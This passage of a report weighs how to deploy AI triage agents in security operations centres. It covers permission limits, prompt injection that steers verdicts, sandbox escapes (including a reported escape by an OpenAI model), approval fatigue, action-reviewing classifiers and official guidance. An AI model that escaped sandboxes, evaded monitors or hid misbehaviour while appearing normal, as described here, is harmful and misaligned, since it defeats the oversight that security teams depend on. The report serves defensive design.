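| Open internet access | Yes, if a fixed tool checks suspicious addresses | Most ways of sending data out | An engineer has to add each new outside service |
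| Permanent access to all records | Yes, if it gets temporary access to the relevant ones | Browsing the whole directory | Delay when an intruder has moved to another machine |
| Searching the logs itself | Yes, if software selects the events | Searches that an attacker has steered | Evidence that the software didn't select |
| Closing alerts | Yes | Real attacks disappearing before anyone sees them | About 54 hours of analysts' time per 1,000 alerts in the earlier example |
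| Reading the alert and related records | No | | |

The first three restrictions have few drawbacks and prevent the worst results of the demonstrations described earlier. The university's triage agent already worked under similar limits, except that it could search the web, and analysts there still found it useful.

Whether to let an agent search for evidence is a harder choice. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which an agent starts from one alert and searches a live log system for evidence, much as a human analyst does. Such an agent can follow a lead that nobody anticipated, but text in one log entry can also influence what it looks at next. If the search tool can only read, a misled search wastes time or misses evidence but doesn't change anything.

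The agent has to keep access to the alert and the related records, because Canale's model missed more attacks without background information about the people and machines.

### A wrong verdict needs no permissions

An attacker who gave Canale's model false evidence could sometimes get it to label a real attack harmless, even though the model had no permissions to misuse. No permission scheme can fix this, because the agent's job is to give a verdict based on the evidence.

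CaMeL doesn't fix it either. It guarantees that untrusted data can't add steps to the plan, but the data may still determine which of the existing steps the program takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach. It is often a minor problem for an email assistant. In a triage program, however, one branch closes the alert and another sends it to an analyst, so an intruder only has to steer the program to the first branch to keep the alert from the analyst. *CaMeLoT* checks a plan before it runs and can express rules about what must eventually happen. A company might use such a rule to ensure that every alert labelled malicious reaches an analyst, but the rule can't ensure that the label is right.

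A company could apply the tracking rule to the verdict, so that the agent may never close an alert on the basis of untrusted data. But every alert from a public web server contains untrusted data, so the agent would never close any of them. It would become the drafting agent from the earlier example. That agent saves analysts less time than one that closes alerts, but it still saves 67 hours per 1,000 alerts.

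One less drastic option is a fixed policy on which alerts the model can close. Canale's policy roughly halved the attacker's success rate. Ordinary code enforced it after the model gave its verdict, so more convincing lies couldn't change the policy. They could still help the attacker get an alert closed if the policy allowed the model to close it.

### Where researchers tested these designs

Researchers have tested the weaker protections on security data, but have mostly tested the stronger ones on office work and programming.

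| Design | What researchers tested it on | Security monitoring? |
|---|---|---|
| Marked fields, keyword filters and fixed answers (Pandey and Bhujang) | Artificial security logs | Yes |
| Filters, firmer instructions and output checks (Karanjai and colleagues) | Network security logs | Yes |
| Fixed policy on closing alerts (Canale) | Simulated alerts | Yes |
| Progent (Narisetty and colleagues, *INFUSE*) | Office tasks and shell commands | No |
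| Sandboxes and Flowsh (Kim, Trampert and colleagues) | Office and shell tasks | No |
| Separate trusted and untrusted agents (Kim, Choi and Lee) | Office and operating-system tasks | No |
| CaMeL, alone and with several agents (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | Office, banking, travel and other professional tasks | No |

The security guarantees should carry over to triage, because they depend on how the system is built, not on what the text is about. But triage might lose less usefulness than office work does, because it rarely needs to send anything outside the company, or more, because investigations are hard to plan in advance.

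The university's read-only agent shows that a restricted agent can help a real security team. But its developers didn't report testing it against attacks, so there is only an argument, not evidence, that it is safe. We can only guess whether CaMeL and Flowsh would be useful in a SOC.

### AI Now's case against technical fixes

The AI Now Institute thinks no common mitigation would have stopped Friendly Fire, its attack on agents that review outside code. Filters and training fail for the reasons given above. Milanov and Khlaaf, who carried out the attack, also give two arguments against relying on restrictions.

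Their first is that sandboxes can fail. In the AI Now Institute's account of the exploit, they point out that an attacker whose program runs inside a sandbox can study the sandbox and look for a way out. They cite two flaws that researchers had found in Claude Code's sandbox in 2026. The escape of OpenAI's model, which became public after they wrote, supports this point. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also accepts that sandboxes can fail, and advises engineers to assume that the model will attack the sandbox.

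This makes a sandbox imperfect but still useful. The attacker needs a flaw in the sandbox as well as a successful injection, and developers can repair that flaw once somebody finds it, which they can't do for prompt injection. To use invented figures, if injections succeed 10% of the time and one in 20 of those leads to an escape, 0.5% of attempts reach the rest of the company. An attacker with a reliable escape would do far better. The best response is to run outside code on a separate machine that holds no passwords and has no connection to the company's network, so that an escape leads to nothing valuable.

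The argument is also much weaker for triage. An attacker can't start exploring a sandbox if the agent can't run programs. Canale's model could only return a few fields of text.

Milanov and Khlaaf's second argument is that restrictions remove the benefit of automation. An agent that can't run commands can't do large jobs by itself, and one that stops for approval needs a person to watch it, "thereby defeating the purpose of the very automation". The measurements support this for the strict sandbox, which completed 2.2% of shell tasks, and for *INFUSE*'s version of Progent. With Flowsh and CaMeL, the losses were substantial, but most of the benefit remained. Flowsh completed about 79% as many shell tasks as the lax sandbox and 62% as many office tasks, without requesting any human input. CaMeL lowered the scores of the two strongest models by 13.4 points.

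With a perfect approver, Flowsh completed 88.2% of office tasks and needed about 1.2 approvals per task. The lax sandbox needed 6.7 to reach the same security. A real approver would make mistakes, and Kim, Trampert and colleagues haven't tested whether people make better decisions when they get fewer requests.

Money and delay are smaller problems for triage. If the model costs 10 cents per alert, using 2.8 times as much text would raise the bill for 1,000 alerts from $100 to about $280. The extra $180 would pay for three hours of an analyst's work at $60 an hour, while the drafting agent saves 67 hours. An extra 13 seconds on a one-minute task doesn't matter much when alerts usually wait longer than that for a person.

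None of these studies measured how much limiting an agent's access would reduce its performance on the job that AI Now attacked. To measure this, researchers would have to give an agent outside libraries with known flaws, run it once with full access and once on an isolated machine, and compare how many flaws it finds. The loss could be small because the agent can still run the library's code on the isolated machine, but some programs work only when they can reach other services.

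No triage agent can meet AI Now's strictest condition, that nobody use its output to make security decisions. But the institute is right that an agent can still give a wrong verdict after engineers have removed its power to do anything else. Whether a company should accept that risk depends on how often its analysts would be wrong without the agent and how many alerts they would never open.

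## Human approval, confidential data and official guidance

Even an agent with tightly limited permissions may occasionally need to disable an account or change a firewall setting. A common safeguard is to have a person approve each such action first. Claude Code, for example, originally asked its user for approval before running any command or changing any file. Anthropic found that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. A related problem is automation bias, in which people accept a machine's judgement without checking it, and this can affect even someone who sees only one recommendation a day.

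### How often people catch a dangerous request

Anthropic measured approval fatigue before it made auto mode the default. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with its agent. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one approval request to a clearly dangerous command. It reports that only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier that reviews the agent's actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its performance didn't decline in longer sessions.

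Adding a person to the classifier would hardly have helped. The testers refused six of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, so the classifier and testers together would have stopped 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product that won this comparison. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a security analyst would. But they knew they were being evaluated, and nobody had disguised the commands, whereas a real attacker would try to make the request look routine.

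In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either started a session this way or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

Frequent approval requests can also use up the time that an agent saves. In the earlier example, an agent that drafts reports saves an analyst four minutes per alert. If that agent needed 6.7 approvals per alert, the lax sandbox's rate per office task, and each took a minute, the analyst would lose more time than the agent saved. At Flowsh's rate of 1.2, most of the saving would remain.

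### Errors that approval doesn't catch

Human approval works best when the agent asks to do something visibly dangerous. An agent that wrongly judges an attack harmless may not ask to do anything, or may only ask an analyst to sign a reassuring report. The analyst then has to notice what is missing. An attacker needs to mislead only the agent if the analyst reads just its summary, but must also convince the analyst of the false explanation if the analyst reads the logs too.

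The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) advises organisations to check an AI tool's output against the evidence and to ask vendors how they prevent automation bias. A SOC could also measure this bias by occasionally giving analysts a report that wrongly calls a simulated attack harmless and counting how often they object. The university team described earlier accepted all 38 of its agent's "harmless" verdicts, and such a test could have shown whether the analysts were checking them.

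### Waiting for a person during an attack

Approval also takes time, which matters more as attacks get faster. The agent that broke into Hugging Face took nearly three actions a minute. If a defender's agent waited ten minutes for permission to cut off a machine, an intruder working at that speed could take about 27 more actions. If nobody saw the request for eight hours overnight, the intruder could take about 1,300. Only defenders face this delay, because attackers don't need anyone's approval.

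In July, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that attackers would soon automate whole intrusions, leaving less opportunity to detect and respond to them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. But fast attacks are older than AI agents. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) points out that the WannaCry ransomware spread between networks without human help and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers. Defenders can respond to some fast attacks with fixed rules, without a language model.

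Delay also matters less when an attack has many stages. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours to take over AISI's hardest simulated network, so a ten-minute wait near the start might have done the defender little harm. The same wait could be disastrous if the intruder was about to delete the company's backups.

### Asking only about rare, damaging actions

The AI Now Institute says that "human oversight is not enough". It discourages people who work under time pressure from using agents, even with tighter restrictions, because automation bias and fatigue would keep them from intervening usefully. Anthropic's experiment strongly supports this view for routine approvals, but it doesn't show that people would do as badly if they had only a few important decisions to make.

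Some evidence suggests that people would review requests better if they saw only rare, high-stakes ones. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. People evidently give plans more thought, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, not because it is dangerous. The case for selective approval is reasonable, but nobody has tested it by sending security analysts rare, high-stakes requests.

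Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in four other countries recommends human approval where an error would do serious harm, such as before an agent resets a system, sends data out of the network or deletes critical records. A request to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed it. The people who design or run the system decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decided this could be manipulated into skipping approval.

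Under the Australian agency's advice on cyber defence, an agent may take urgent action alone if the action is narrow in scope, reversible and approved in advance. For example, a company could allow its agent to disconnect up to five employees' laptops an hour, for 30 minutes each, but never a server. An attacker who took control of the agent could then disconnect a few employees but couldn't lock out the whole security team. A person would still have to approve anything more drastic.

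### Sending data to a model provider

A company can lose some confidentiality by using an agent, even if nobody hijacks it. If the model runs on a provider's computers, the provider receives everything the agent reads. The logs may include staff names, internal addresses and sometimes passwords. As Happe and Cito warned, the provider also receives details of any flaw a testing agent finds. Someone who broke into the provider could learn about unfixed flaws at many of its customers.

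Some of this information becomes less dangerous with time. A flaw is of little use to an attacker once the company has fixed it, and the joint guidance recommends credentials that expire when a job ends. But a fix can take months, and lists of customers or staff may stay sensitive for years.

A company can reduce the exposure by contract. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests asking a vendor what data it keeps, whether it trains models on it, and which countries' laws apply where it stores the data. A promise not to train on the data is useful, but the provider may still keep a copy, and its staff may be able to look at it. Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with auto mode included real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The comparison used only accounts whose owners had agreed to this, but a customer who hasn't agreed still has to trust the provider to honour that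 choice.

Redaction removes sensitive details before they leave the company. Software can delete passwords with little loss, since the model rarely needs them. It can also replace each name and address with a consistent label, so the model can still link two logins by the same person. But a label like "server 14" can hide the fact that the server holds the payroll, which affects how urgent an alert is. Company records made Canale's triage model more accurate, so heavy redaction would probably reduce that benefit. Redaction is least useful when an agent is looking for flaws in code, because the flaw itself is the sensitive information.

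The third option is to run an open-weight model on the company's own machines, as the university's triage team did. No outside provider receives the data, but the model is usually weaker. AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at attacking networks. Open-weight models also resist prompt injection less well, which may matter more to a SOC. In Google DeepMind's test with attacking agents, the attacks succeeded against three open-weight models in nearly every scenario, while the best closed model resisted them in about two-thirds. A company that hosts its own model to keep data confidential may therefore make it easier for an attacker to hijack the agent.

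| Option | Who receives the data | What the company has to trust | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, with a contract | The provider | The provider's promises and security | Confidential data leaves the company |
| Hosted model, with redaction | The provider, with some details removed | Software that finds the sensitive details | The model loses useful context |
| Open-weight model on the company's machines | Nobody outside | The company's engineers and the model's maker | Weaker performance and less resistance to injection |

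A company that hosts its own copy of a model can keep using it if the provider's service is cut off. The Stack's *Microsoft CEO warns over concentrated AI model dependency, “hollowed out” firms* reports that the US government forced Anthropic to cut off worldwide access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic has since released newer versions of both, but a similar interruption could leave a SOC without its triage agent during an attack. Self-hosting doesn't remove every risk, because Happe and Cito warn that both open and closed models could contain hidden behaviour triggered by certain inputs.

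According to ITPro, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has made the broader complaint that businesses using AI are "paying twice", because the providers also gain access to their proprietary data. Microsoft has an interest in this argument, since it sells AI products that compete with those of the providers he criticises.

### Do attackers give anything away?

Attackers who use hosted models also reveal their work to the provider. According to Happe and Cito, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish periodic reports on how criminals and spies misuse their models. A provider that notices misuse can ban the account, and it may learn who the targets are. In this respect, attackers are worse off than defenders, because the provider has no reason to punish a company for defending itself.

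But the reports cover only the attackers that providers noticed. Happe and Cito found that only one of the papers they reviewed mentioned trouble with a model's safeguards, which simple role-play got around. Those papers are from 2025 or earlier, and safeguards may be stronger now. Attackers can also avoid the provider by running open-weight models or buying access to criminal services without safeguards. They lose some capability but gain privacy, much as a self-hosting defender does.

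Both attackers and defenders can lose something by using hosted models, but an honest company with a lot of confidential data usually has more to lose. If its customers' medical records leak, the company can't make them private again, whereas a banned attacker can often open another account under a false name. For a spy, though, exposure could end an operation that took months to prepare.

### What public bodies advise

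The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) and its partners announced the joint guidance on 1 May 2026. Under the guidance, organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They should start with small deployments, expand them gradually and put the ability to contain and reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency.

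Taken literally, this advice would rule out most triage agents, because a SOC's records are sensitive. Yet the Australian Signals Directorate, which led the joint guidance, also encourages defenders to use AI for triage. Its example is a platform that combines account, network and cloud records, suppresses false alarms and gives analysts a list of the most important incidents. The two positions may be compatible because the platform advises people and doesn't act alone. But misleading input could still cause the platform to suppress a real alert, and the Australian advice doesn't specify how much of that risk is acceptable.

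The NCSC published interim advice on agents on 20 August. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the main recommendations as sandboxing, human oversight and tight control of access. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) explains that an organisation should first decide whether an agent needs to act alone, and shouldn't rely on safety features built into the model. *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* (Greenberg) reports that, under the NCSC's readiness test, nobody should deploy an agent whose actions they can't understand, monitor or contain. DIGIT reports that formal guidance will eventually replace this advice.

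In September, Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, went further and argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as a result. His argument is close to the thesis that AI favours attackers, but it doesn't depend on agents being hijacked. His NCSC post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, begins with a saying that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. A defender who has to persuade several departments before changing a server would be slower even with an agent that nobody could mislead. Chismon also thinks defenders can do a lot to make agents more useful.

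The British government is acting on that belief. NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a national programme to build agents that detect, analyse and respond to attacks. Some agents will look for weaknesses and others will defend against them, and Computer Weekly reports that they won't necessarily need human intervention. The NCSC says this will require reliable and explainable AI. The system's security will depend heavily on whether the NCSC follows its own advice about containment.

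In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a profile for AI and cybersecurity with three parts: securing AI systems, defending with AI, and thwarting attacks that use AI. The security company Darktrace says that organisations have to address all three together. Since one part covers defending with AI, NIST appears to expect organisations to use AI for defence.

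| Source | Sensitive access | Human approval | AI agents in cyber defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and partners | Never broad; low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only | Before actions that are costly or hard to reverse | Not ruled out, but the limit on sensitive tasks would exclude many |
| Australian Signals Directorate, on cyber defence | As little as possible | Before high-impact actions or changes to systems | Encouraged, with strict limits |
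| NCSC interim advice | Tightly controlled | Depends on how much autonomy the agent needs | Allowed if the organisation can understand, monitor and contain them |
| AI Now Institute | None for an agent that reads untrusted data | Not enough | Advises against |

The public bodies and AI Now agree on much of the danger. Both expect prompt injection to remain a threat and warn against combining untrusted text with powerful permissions. For a hospital or power company deciding what to install this year, the joint guidance may be nearly as restrictive as AI Now's advice.

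The agencies and AI Now disagree about whether to loosen the restrictions over time. The agencies treat them as a starting point, and the Australian Signals Directorate says agents can gain autonomy as tests give people more confidence in them. AI Now thinks the weakness comes from how language models work, and that more testing therefore wouldn't justify giving them more access. The evidence on planted text supports AI Now's doubt that training alone will solve the problem. But a company can also gain confidence from a sandbox or a read-only connection, which limits the damage even when the model fails. The agencies' gradual approach is therefore reasonable if each increase in access depends on tests of the whole system and not just on a better model.

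### Treating the model as a possible insider risk

On 10 October 2026, Nadella proposed that companies assume any advanced model could be compromised, and manage it as they would a powerful employee. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports that the proposal covers both closed and open-weight models. Nadella doesn't claim that the models are malicious. An insider with access to important systems can make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control, and companies already respond to this risk by checking identities, limiting privileges and recording what people do.

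Nadella wants these controls to be outside the model, so that a misled model can't change them. A company should decide for itself what the model may reach, test the whole system continually and keep records that nobody can alter. No model should check its own work, and no important result should depend on a single model. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task, and companies should tell the people affected when something goes wrong.

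The comparison with employees is helpful because organisations have never been able to guarantee that an administrator won't fall for a trick, yet they give administrators access and try to limit the damage. But one attack can work on every copy of a model at once, whereas a criminal usually has to deceive employees separately. Using a second model as a check may not solve this, since Friendly Fire worked without changes on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. A check in ordinary code is less likely to fail in the same way.

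Somebody has to notice a problem before using the emergency brake, and the joint guidance warns that a hijacked agent can appear to work normally while it steals data or disables defences. Stopping the agent also stops whatever protection it was providing, so an attacker might deliberately make it misbehave to get it switched off. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore advises organisations to test how their defence would continue if an AI tool failed or an attacker took control of it. A SOC that no longer has enough people to read its most important alerts couldn't safely use the brake.
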